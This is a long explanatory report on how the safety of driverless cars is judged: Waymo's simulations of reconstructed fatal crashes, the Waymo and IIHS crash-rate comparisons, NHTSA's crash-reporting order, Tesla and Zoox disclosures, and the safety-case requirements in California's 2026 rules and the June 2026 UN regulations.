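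Finally, engineers can reconstruct a real crash between human road users and replace one of the drivers with the automated driving system (ADS). Waymo's best-known simulation study did this.

### Why the total of simulated miles means little

By 2021, Waymo was describing simulated deployments over billions of miles. Driving 275 million miles without a death would show a fleet to be no deadlier than human drivers, but only if those miles were a fair sample of real driving, which simulated miles may not be. A company that replays the same 10,000 recorded miles 100,000 times can report a billion miles, but it has tested only the situations that arose in the original 10,000.

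A small number of miles can be more informative than a large number. For example, five thousand near-crashes, each lasting a tenth of a mile, add up to only 500 miles, but they may reveal more about emergency braking than a billion miles on quiet roads.

The total also doesn't show how realistic the simulation was. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) criticises earlier methods that ignored the car's perception or represented it with a simple correction factor. If a simulator gives the software a pedestrian's exact position, it can test whether the car brakes correctly but not whether the car would have detected the pedestrian.

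### Fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) tested Waymo's software in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran a driverless taxi service. All the researchers worked for Waymo.

The researchers obtained usable records for 91 of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. In simulation, they replaced drivers with Waymo's software only in cars and other light vehicles, and only on roads that Waymo had mapped and that had speed limits of 45 mph or less, which left 72 crashes. For some of these, they replaced each driver in turn, bringing the total to 91 simulations.

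An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing who wanted the results or why. The researchers then started each simulation with the other party beyond the range of the car's sensors. They generally timed the car's approach so that the two would collide if neither reacted, and assumed the other party would do nothing to avoid the crash. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

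The authors separated initiators, whose unexpected move led to the crash, from responders, who had to react to it.

| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Crash unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all four less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo car's path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 mph to 13 mph. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

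The perfect score for initiators is limited evidence of safety because many of the human initiators had run a red light, drifted out of their lane or turned across oncoming traffic. A car that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids many of these crashes almost by design. The result shows that the software did not repeat the human drivers' errors, but it does not measure how often the software makes errors of its own. Even if we treat the 52 cases as a random sample, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent on the failure rate.

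The responder cases were a harder test, but the choice of crashes still favoured the software. In every case a human driver had failed to prevent a death, and a different human might have done better. The sample also left out the dangerous moments that people had survived, some of which the software might have handled badly.

Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The records mostly omitted surrounding traffic, the simulator reproduced the sensors' average performance but not the times they performed badly, and the car avoided some crashes by small margins.

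Waymo was more confident in public. It announced in *Replaying real life* (2021) that its software had avoided or mitigated 100 per cent of the crashes, except those in which another vehicle struck the Waymo car from behind. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) described the research as part of the industry's effort to convince consumers and regulators that its cars would make roads safer.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

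A fairer test compares the software with another driver in the same situation. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) used a computer model of a sober human who is always watching the danger. No real driver is that consistent, so the model sets a higher standard than the people who had crashed in Chandler.

In 16 conflicts that another road user had started, Waymo's software prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, and the model reduced it by 84 per cent.

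A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The results may also date from 2021 or earlier. In the 2021 study, the software had to brake hard or swerve to avoid 12 of the responder crashes, and it reduced the severity of another four. The later paper has the same totals of 16 conflicts and 12 prevented crashes, so it probably reuses those simulations. If so, it is useful evidence about how to set a human benchmark but weak evidence about the software in Waymo's cars in 2026.

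The CrashSim paper also mainly contributes a method. Better crash scenarios can make a company's tests more demanding, but outsiders still need the results of those tests to judge its cars.

### Events that the simulator leaves out

A simulator can test a car only on events that the simulator contains or can generate. Rare events are the easiest to leave out, but together they may not be rare. Suppose there are 1,000 hazards, such as a loose tarpaulin or a horse on a slip road, and a car meets each of them once every 10 million miles on average. It will then meet one of the thousand about every 10,000 miles. If the simulator includes none of them, no number of simulated miles will show how the car would handle them.

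Waymo's researchers accept much of this objection. In the 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues wrote that an automated driving system may fail in ways that human drivers do not, and that records of human crashes cannot reveal all of those failures. They added that Waymo does not rely on such simulations alone. Its engineers also analyse the design for possible failures and consider adding every collision they observe to a library of thousands of test scenarios. The company introduces its cars gradually, starting with trained staff aboard. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* also rejects any decision based entirely on simulation or entirely on driving.

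This works well for hazards that an engineer can imagine or that a car has already met. Any other hazard has to occur on a road before it can enter the library, and the first car to meet it may have nobody in the driver's seat. Road testing with a safety driver reduces that risk but does not remove it. In the example above, 50,000 test miles would reveal about five of the thousand hazards.

### How the UN and EU rules check a simulator

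Regulators considered simulation partly because track tests could not cover enough situations. In the workshop presentation *Certification of AVs*, Balcombe (2020) explained that it was not feasible to define track tests for every combination of system and operational design domain (ODD). Developers also cannot repeat a large set of track tests for every software release. Under the approach Balcombe outlined, companies would choose their own simulation tools, and regulators might specify how to validate them.

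In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, virtual testing tools must meet "strict credibility criteria", and companies must combine simulation with track tests and trials on real roads. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) had already set criteria for judging virtual test results in the EU.

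GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a June proposal that would make companies document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, the linked programs that represent the car, its sensors and its surroundings. For example, a company using a simulator to show that its car stops for pedestrians might state that the simulator is reliable only for dry roads in daylight at speeds of up to 40 mph.

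The company then checks the programs themselves for problems such as coding errors and results that change when they should not, for instance when the same test runs on a faster computer.

The company then validates the simulator by comparing it with the real car. It drives the car towards a dummy pedestrian on a track, runs the same test in the simulator, and compares when the car detects the dummy, how hard it brakes and where it stops. If the real car needs 28 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 25, the error hardly matters when the dummy is 50 metres away. At 26 metres, however, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits the dummy. The company must either correct the simulator or stop using it for such close cases.

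The authority then decides whether the tool suits the company's purpose, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft UN text by the law firm Sidley. The authority also needs confirmatory tests, which check a selection of the company's claims. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs allows these tests to be virtual if they fall within the tool's scope and capability. In this example, a wet road at night is outside the simulator's scope, so the company would need other evidence, such as a track test.

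An accurate simulator can still run the wrong scenarios, so the same guidance treats coverage separately from accuracy. An assessor can consider the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with road rules, but none of these is enough alone. This makes it harder for a company to substitute a large amount of testing for a varied set of tests, though it cannot guarantee that anyone has thought of every hazard.

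### What counts in California

California's rules don't count simulated miles toward the minimums. The California DMV defines testing as operating an autonomous vehicle on public roads, so a robotaxi company must drive both of its 50,000-mile minimums on those roads.

Track tests still come before road testing, as they did under the California Code of Regulations before its 2026 revision. The rule sets no standard course, number of runs or pass mark.

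Applicants for a California DMV permit can include simulation in their safety case. They must describe their testing and analysis, and may explain how these cover both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. Simulation is an obvious way to do part of this, but the DMV doesn't prescribe a single method or standard. It asks only for a description of the evidence, so it may never see the full simulation results.

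The rule mentions simulation more directly for changes to a deployment permit, such as adding a new area. For these, the California DMV requires an updated safety case supported by data from "on-road testing or virtual simulation". Simulation can therefore support an expansion, but it does not replace the 25,000 new test miles that a robotaxi company must drive.

The company may also rely on simulation when it certifies that its vehicles are safe to deploy. Unlike the UN rules, California's permit rules do not specifically require the company to show that its simulator's results match those of physical tests, although the DMV can request more information.

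## What did crash statistics show, and who relied on them?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers in the same areas. The company's researchers published this result in 2025, and an institute funded by car insurers found a similar one in 2026. Nobody can yet make the same comparison for other robotaxi companies, because they publish too little about how far their cars drive. Regulators have used crash reports mainly to follow up on particular incidents. Neither the federal government nor the California DMV requires a company to show that its cars crash less often than people do.

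### The federal reporting order

Most public research on driverless crashes starts with reports filed under the Standing General Order, which the federal regulator NHTSA issued in June 2021 and has since amended three times. The order applies to companies that make or operate cars with an automated driving system (ADS), and to makers of level 2 driver assistance. They must report crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The 30-second window is meant to include crashes in which a human takes over just before impact.

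The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report an ADS crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month. The deadline is counted from when the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story it has not verified. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or false reports.

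Until June 2025, companies had one day to report deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, and they had to report every ADS crash, however slight. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff on call at weekends, although the agency often began its own follow-up several days later. NHTSA also stopped asking several companies to report the same crash. It estimates that complying with the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

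Under the amendment, if a crash causes $1,000 of damage or less and isn't serious in any other way, the company reports it only if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. The company must still report a robotaxi that taps the car in front, but may not have to report one that another driver taps from behind. A fall in reports after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of safer driving. The share of reported crashes in which the robotaxi struck something will also tend to rise, even if driving doesn't change.

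### Why a count is not a rate

News stories usually give the number of crashes. Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covered Tesla's first robotaxi service, which had human safety monitors aboard. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) covered the first two months of the company's Cybercab service. A crash count is hard to judge without the miles driven, since eight crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but might be an excellent record over 10 million.

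Neither the federal order nor any other national rule requires companies to report mileage, though California collects some mileage data. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless miles by city, but other companies release very limited figures or none.

Even when mileage is known, a comparison of crash rates can be badly wrong if the two sides count different kinds of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined 372 reports of crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, which gives a rate of 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, counting only those reported to the police, so Waymo's rate appears 83 per cent higher.

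Waymo had to report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers do not report roughly half of their crashes to the police. A fair comparison has to remove the trivial incidents from Waymo's count, add the unreported crashes to the human count, or look only at crashes serious enough that nearly everyone reports them.

### Waymo's 56.7 million miles

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) used the second and third of these methods in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat, up to January 2025. They took the crashes from the federal reports and the mileage from Waymo. For the human benchmark, they combined police crash records with state estimates of how far people drive, matched to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo's driverless service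 did not yet use freeways, so the benchmark covers surface streets.

The study compares rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment, and with a suspected serious injury or death. The human rate for any reported injury needs the largest correction, because about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If police records show two injury crashes per million miles, the corrected rate is about three. This correction makes Waymo look better relative to human drivers, and it assumes that the crashes people fail to report resemble the minor ones that Waymo has to report. Under-reporting is a smaller problem for the other two kinds of crash.

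Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark in all three classes, and the differences were statistically significant. Among the eleven crash types the researchers compared, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes of this type (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer with an airbag deployment (76 to 98 per cent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle crashes. No type was significantly more frequent.

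Waymo has since updated the comparison several times. Fortune (2026) reported the results at 127 million miles, and Waymo published the later ones, including *From the road* (2026) in June and the latest in September.

| Driverless miles | Fewer crashes with serious or fatal injury | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 91% | 80% |
| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million (to March 2026) | 94% | 82% |
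| 270 million (to June 2026) | 95% | 82% |

These figures suggest that Waymo's record has held up as it has expanded. But each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, so a decline would show up slowly. If the reduction in injury crashes had fallen to 77 per cent over the latest 50 million miles, the cumulative figure would have dropped by only about one percentage point.

Waymo also announced that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. This estimate is the difference between the number the benchmark predicts (about 1,026) and the number that occurred (about 185), so its accuracy depends on the benchmark's accuracy.

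### An independent analysis

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger wrote their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They removed trivial incidents from Waymo's data instead of adding unreported crashes to the data on human drivers.

They started with 1,692 federal records from all companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, incidents in which a human was driving, and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, which left 736. The three authors read the company's account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They kept the doubtful cases, which counted against the automated cars. Of the 159 crashes that remained, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

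| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so it means very little. The San Francisco figure matters more, because Waymo drove about a third of its miles there and its advantage was much smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

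Adjusting for where Waymo drove barely changes the published result. The human total comes mostly from Phoenix and Los Angeles, where human crash rates are higher, so the unadjusted comparison might make Waymo look safer than it is. If we apply each area's human rate to the miles Waymo drove there, human drivers would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 per cent fewer.

The researchers' judgement of what people would report matters more. If we count only the 25 Waymo crashes they were confident about, the reduction is 88 per cent. Waymo's rate would equal the human rate only if they had wrongly discarded about 140 of the 308 Waymo incidents they judged too minor. An error that large is unlikely, because the federal reports mention police involvement in only 16 per cent of the incidents the researchers discarded across all companies.

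Teoh and colleagues found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82 per cent, although the two used very different human benchmarks. IIHS used 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's September figures imply about 3.8. Correcting for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure to only about 2.2, so the rest of the gap must come from other choices, such as which streets and years to include. Waymo also counted more of its own crashes as injury crashes, which roughly offsets its higher benchmark.

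### Objections to the comparison

One objection is that Waymo employees produced the original study. The IIHS analysis partly answers this, but it also relied on Waymo's mileage figures and Waymo's own accounts of crashes. Two of its authors had previously worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist for studies of this kind. Still, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage threefold for that to explain the whole difference in the IIHS study, and it faces federal penalties if it hides crashes.

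Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating it does not prove a car safe, but argue that how people actually drive is also a legitimate standard. Professional drivers are another possible benchmark, since robotaxi rides often replace rides with them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares automated cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Its crash rates range from about 14 to 64 per million miles, many times the police-reported rate for the area, probably because company records include minor collisions that are never reported to the police. Whether a robotaxi looks safe in this comparison depends heavily on which company's records supply the benchmark.

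Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. Waymo's cars probably also did more of their driving than humans did on slow streets, where crashes tend to be less severe. IIHS could not correct for this because the mileage data do not show how far either group drove at each speed limit.

There is still little evidence on deaths. IIHS found no fatal crashes involving an automated car in its study period, but average human drivers would have been involved in only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo's later reports combine deaths with serious injuries, which gives the company enough events to measure but does not show the rate of deaths alone.

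Empty cars make Waymo's injury figures look better than its driving alone would. In 31 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. Jang (2026) estimated in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. They have less effect on the 68 per cent figure, which includes crashes that only damaged property. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, though robotaxis could cancel it by adding traffic.

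Other drivers caused most of Waymo's crashes. IIHS judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and might have been in another five. Leaving out the crashes that other drivers caused would improve Waymo's record, but the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, so counting every crash for both is fairer.

Counting every crash also avoids relying on the operator's account of who was to blame. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts and compared its answers with the coded record of where the vehicles made contact. The automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, according to the contact record, but the model identified only seven of these from the written accounts.

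A car can also contribute to a crash that another driver appears to have caused, for instance by braking without good reason and being hit from behind. If Waymo's cars did this often, other drivers should run into them more often than into human-driven cars. IIHS found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often, although the confidence interval just includes no difference.

### What Tesla and Zoox disclose

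Outsiders know much less about the other services. The IIHS sample has 53 crashes involving Zoox cars, ten serious enough that someone might have called the police. Waymo had 89 such crashes, including those with a safety driver aboard. Zoox may have had fewer because it drove more safely or because it drove far less, and nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing its mileage.

Tesla has published a little more. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made to investors in July. The federal order has no "notable" category. Even if the term meant no crashes worth reporting to the police, an average human driver in the areas IIHS studied would have about a 21 per cent chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

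Tesla also withheld the descriptions of its crashes from the public. The federal order lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative, which is the written account of what happened. NHTSA still receives the full text. Most of the narratives that IIHS read had redactions, but Tesla was the only company to withhold every narrative about its automated cars, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

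Tesla released all 17 crash narratives in May 2026. Most of the crashes were not the fault of the automated system. In two of them, the car got stuck and a remote employee took control, then hit a metal fence at 8 mph in one case and a construction barricade at 9 mph in the other. Electrek (2026) reported a third crash of this kind, in Houston, in July. Without the narratives, a reader would probably have blamed the software for the first two. Outsiders still cannot calculate how risky the remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often its staff take control.

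Researchers can learn something about companies that do not publish mileage from the mix of their crashes. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from all operators and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit it from behind.

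But the mix of crashes doesn't show how often they happen. If a company's cars had ten times as many crashes of every type, the mix would be the same. Waymo's crashes also dominate the data. When Jang left Waymo out, the rear-end figure was similar (about 14 per 100), but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 45.

### How regulators used the reports

NHTSA designed the order to find possible defects in automated driving and driver assistance, and it describes the reports as a primary source of information about them. Officials look for patterns across crashes and for individual cases that deserve an investigation. As with disengagement reports, they can do this without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove.

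NHTSA can also take action against a company solely for failing to report a crash properly. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. NHTSA obtained a consent order against Cruise because it had not reported the crash fully.

NHTSA has to ask companies for exposure data. In July 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office wrote to Tesla for information about its Austin robotaxi service, including fleet size. Tesla answered in meetings and requested confidentiality, so no public version of its response existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025).

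The order is less suited to monitoring whether driverless cars are safer than people. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argues in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to stop companies from withholding whole narratives. They also consider their own method unsustainable, because people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow. Jang's language model might replace those readers, but it identified the type of crash correctly only 74 per cent of the time. It also cannot recover details the operator left out. In 46 per cent of the crashes for which the coded data named a police agency, the narrative never mentioned the police and led the model to classify the crash as too minor to report.

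California's 2026 rules require companies applying to deploy driverless cars to give the DMV their federal crash reports and records of hard braking. The rules do not require a comparison with human drivers, and the DMV turned down Waymo's offer to report such a comparison instead of disengagements. The CPUC, which licenses the passenger service, rejected a crash analysis by San Francisco officials when it approved paid rides in 2023.

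The California DMV has, however, relaxed another rule because it expects to receive more data. Its draft would have required truck companies to list every route and local road they planned to use. The DMV dropped that requirement, explaining that it could judge the trucks from their safety cases, the operating data that companies file with their applications and regularly afterwards, and the information it can now demand about particular incidents.

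## What is a safety case, and how did it become the main document for approval?

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. California has required companies to describe one since its 2026 rules took effect, and two UN regulations adopted in June 2026 made it central to approval.

Regulators turned to safety cases, which can combine test miles, simulation and crash statistics, because none of these could show on its own whether a driverless car was safe. But the company writes the safety case for its own product, and California asks to see only a description of it.

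### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat in one district of a city, in daylight, on dry streets with speed limits of 30 mph or less. Its main claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk under these conditions, which are called the operational design domain (ODD). No test can establish this directly, so the company divides the claim into smaller ones that it can support.

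| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car stops for pedestrians | Track tests with dummies, simulation, road miles | All the dummies were adult-sized, and the sensors may detect small children later |
| If a part fails, the car stops safely | Tests in which engineers disable one part at a time | One damaged cable can cut power to both the main computer and its backup |
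| The car never drives outside its ODD | Tests at the edge of the district and at dusk | Heavy rain can start faster than the car can find a place to stop |
| Remote staff can help a stuck car quickly | Response times from road testing | A power cut could strand 50 cars while ten people are on shift |
| The company finds and fixes new problems | Incident and repair records | Engineers have stopped reporting near misses because they delay the launch |

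Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column defeaters. Some are reasons to think the claim is false, while others are only reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. The tests with adult-sized dummies don't show that the car would hit a child, but they can't rule it out. The company could repeat the tests with smaller dummies, or narrow the ODD to keep the cars away from schools. It could also argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept.

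The company must then show that the sub-claims together prove the main claim. In this example they don't, because all five could be true and the cars could still be dangerous. None of the five covers an attacker who takes control of the cars over the internet.

Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, it should be only 77 per cent confident that all five are true. A real safety case may have hundreds of claims. Companies rarely multiply probabilities this way, partly because the doubts are seldom independent. But a reviewer who finds each claim convincing may still be too confident in the whole case.

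### From oil platforms to robotaxis

British regulators already required similar documents for nuclear sites in 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore platform submit a safety case to the regulator, and regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Under the older approach, an operator could follow detailed rules without working out what might go wrong on its own platform.

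Driverless cars had a similar problem. The main standard for safety in car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions and takes into account whether a driver could keep control after one. It was not written for a car that has no driver and may make a bad decision even when all its parts are working. In 2020, the standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University led the drafting. The standard requires developers to produce a safety case, have it independently assessed, and consider long lists of hazards and common mistakes in reasoning. It sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate, so developers have to justify their own definition of safe enough.

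The truck developer Aurora published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim was that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divided this claim into five parts: the vehicles had to be proficient in normal driving, safe when something fails, continuously improving, resilient against misuse and attack, and made by a trustworthy company.

Waymo published its own method in 2023. It sorts hazards by whether they come from the car's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), its driving (such as turning across oncoming traffic) or daily service (such as a passenger leaving a door open). These outlines show how each company organises its argument but do not contain the evidence, so a reader cannot use them to judge whether the cars are safe.

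### What the auditors checked

Waymo (2025) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. According to Waymo, the auditors reviewed its policies for making claims, finding evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. The auditors concluded that the programme met ISO 15026-2, an international standard that covers safety cases, and followed all the guidance on assessing safety cases from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group.

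TÜV SÜD also audited Waymo's remote assistance, spending several days watching the staff at work. It had earlier reviewed the company's programme for working with police and firefighters.

These audits are useful evidence that Waymo has a proper process and follows it, but they do not independently establish that its cars are safe. An auditor can confirm that a company records every doubt about its pedestrian tests without judging whether the company has answered those doubts correctly.

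The guidance also came from the industry. When Waymo (2024) announced the earlier review, it said it had spent years informing industry best practices. Such involvement is common in technical fields, where the people who know most about a subject often work for the companies involved. But a good audit result then shows that a safety case meets the industry's own view of what is sound, which outsiders might consider too lenient.

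### California's fourteen elements

California took its list of contents from the same consortium. The California DMV describes the elements as industry best practice and a framework for evaluating a company's overall approach. An applicant must describe its evidence in five areas:

- functional safety, which concerns malfunctions
- safety of the intended function, which concerns dangerous behaviour when nothing has broken
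- artificial intelligence safety, which concerns risks specific to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety, which concerns how the company runs the fleet

The second area covers errors such as a car wrongly predicting that a pedestrian will wait. A company might not have to report this as a system failure, but its safety case should explain how it finds and corrects such errors.

The description must also cover 14 "core safety information elements", which the California DMV lists in its definition of a safety case:

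| Subject | Elements |
|---|---|
| The vehicle and its use | Intended use; ODD\*; system design; integration with the base vehicle |
| Testing | Verification and validation |
| People | Interaction between people and the system; interaction with first responders\*; prevention of misuse\* |
| The company | Safety management system; fleet operation and maintenance; remote operations\* |
| When things go wrong | Incident response; response to crashes; cybersecurity |

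The four elements marked with an asterisk apply only to driverless testing and deployment, so a company testing with a safety driver has to cover only the other ten. An applicant for deployment may leave out an element that does not apply, but must explain why.

The rule is stricter about some elements than others. The description of remote operations must give the average and maximum delay in the connection between the car and the remote staff, and explain how the company tested that the service can cope with such delays. The description of the safety management system must include examples of safety incidents and how the company dealt with them. The description of testing must cover the company's processes, including how it handles failed tests, but the rule only suggests what else it "may" contain and does not expressly require the number of tests the car failed. The description of system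 design need only cover the non-proprietary aspects.

None of the 14 elements requires a comparison with human crash rates. Waymo would presumably include one in its argument, since its record is good, but a company without such a record could rely on other evidence.

### What California removed from the draft

The California DMV made the requirement less demanding between April 2025 and April 2026. It agreed to accept a description instead of the full evidence, and it removed wording that called for a "completed" safety case and for "compliance with" the five areas. The DMV explained that companies must keep refining a safety case throughout a system's life, and that no single standard covers all of automated driving. An applicant must instead say which standards and methods it used.

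Removing "completed" was sensible, because a safety case that nobody expects to change would soon be out of date. The lack of a single standard is harder to deal with. One company may follow UL 4600 while another combines ISO standards with its own methods, and the DMV has to decide whether each choice is good enough. Having no single standard lets companies improve their methods, but it makes their applications hard to compare.

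The DMV also dropped requirements for some information that would have helped it check the argument. The draft would have required applicants for driverless testing to explain what caused each hard-braking event and what they had done about it, but the adopted rule requires only data on the events. Under the draft, companies would also have had to state how many people would retrieve stranded cars, where they would be based and how quickly they would arrive. Companies replied that these details change with demand, and the DMV required only a description of the team's responsibilities. In the small safety case above, these details would have helped an official judge whether the company could cope with a power cut.

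The most important change was the decision, described earlier, to drop the duty to send in a revised safety case after any material change.

The effect depends on the permit. Testing permits last two years, and a company renewing a driverless testing permit must describe its safety case again. Deployment permits do not expire, so a company that already sells rides could replace most of its driving software without sending the DMV a new description. It would have to send one only if the DMV asked or if it also wanted to change its operating conditions. The DMV could have kept the duty and defined a material change as, for example, a new generation of driving software or the removal of a type of sensor.

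### The two UN regulations

Several dozen governments set vehicle rules through a UN forum, which adopted two regulations on automated driving on 24 June 2026. The two have similar requirements but belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. The Global Technical Regulation was made under a 1998 agreement, which also includes countries that let manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

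Both rely mainly on the company's safety case, its safety management system and reports from cars in service. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that these count for more than strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*.

As Sidley explains, the safety case must define the safety objectives, identify the hazards and show that the company has reduced them and tested the system for its intended use. The requirements for driving behaviour are general. For example, the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe.

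The safety management system is the set of procedures by which the company finds, assesses and corrects risks throughout the product's life. A safety case that was sound at approval can be wrong six months later because of a software update or a change in the traffic, and the safety management system is supposed to ensure that the company notices. The UN rules require periodic independent audits of the system, both internal and external, whereas California requires only a description of it.

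Such an audit can easily turn into a check that documents exist. GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposals to shorten the guidance for approval authorities. One would replace a sentence about ensuring "effective communication channels" with one about the existence of such channels. Another would replace the expectation that the company actively develops its staff's competence with a reference to the existence and maintenance of training plans. The stated aim is streamlining, but an auditor who follows the shorter text might confirm that a company has an incident hotline without asking whether anyone uses it.

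Besides checking simulators and running confirmatory tests, authorities may ask for demonstrations and audits. Once the cars are in service, the company must notify the authority of critical events, report serious ones within a short period, and report wider trends periodically. The cars must also record safety-related data in a standard format, which helps investigators avoid relying on the company's account of a crash.

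The rules are still developing. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed amendments that would require a recovery plan for failures affecting a whole fleet and harmonise audits of safety management systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animal welfare, proposed counting animals as road users. Other experts pointed out that the regulation already lists animal behaviour among the things a car may meet, and asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. The experts agreed to discuss the proposal further.

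### How good is a competent and careful driver?

The UN rules require an automated driving system (ADS) to drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than average human driving, but the rules do not quantify it.

Draft guidance lets the company choose how to determine and apply the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the company must explain its method and take national differences into account where they matter. It may compare its system with a model of a driver, show that the system behaves as a careful driver would, or combine several methods. The guidance does not presume that any method is better than the others.

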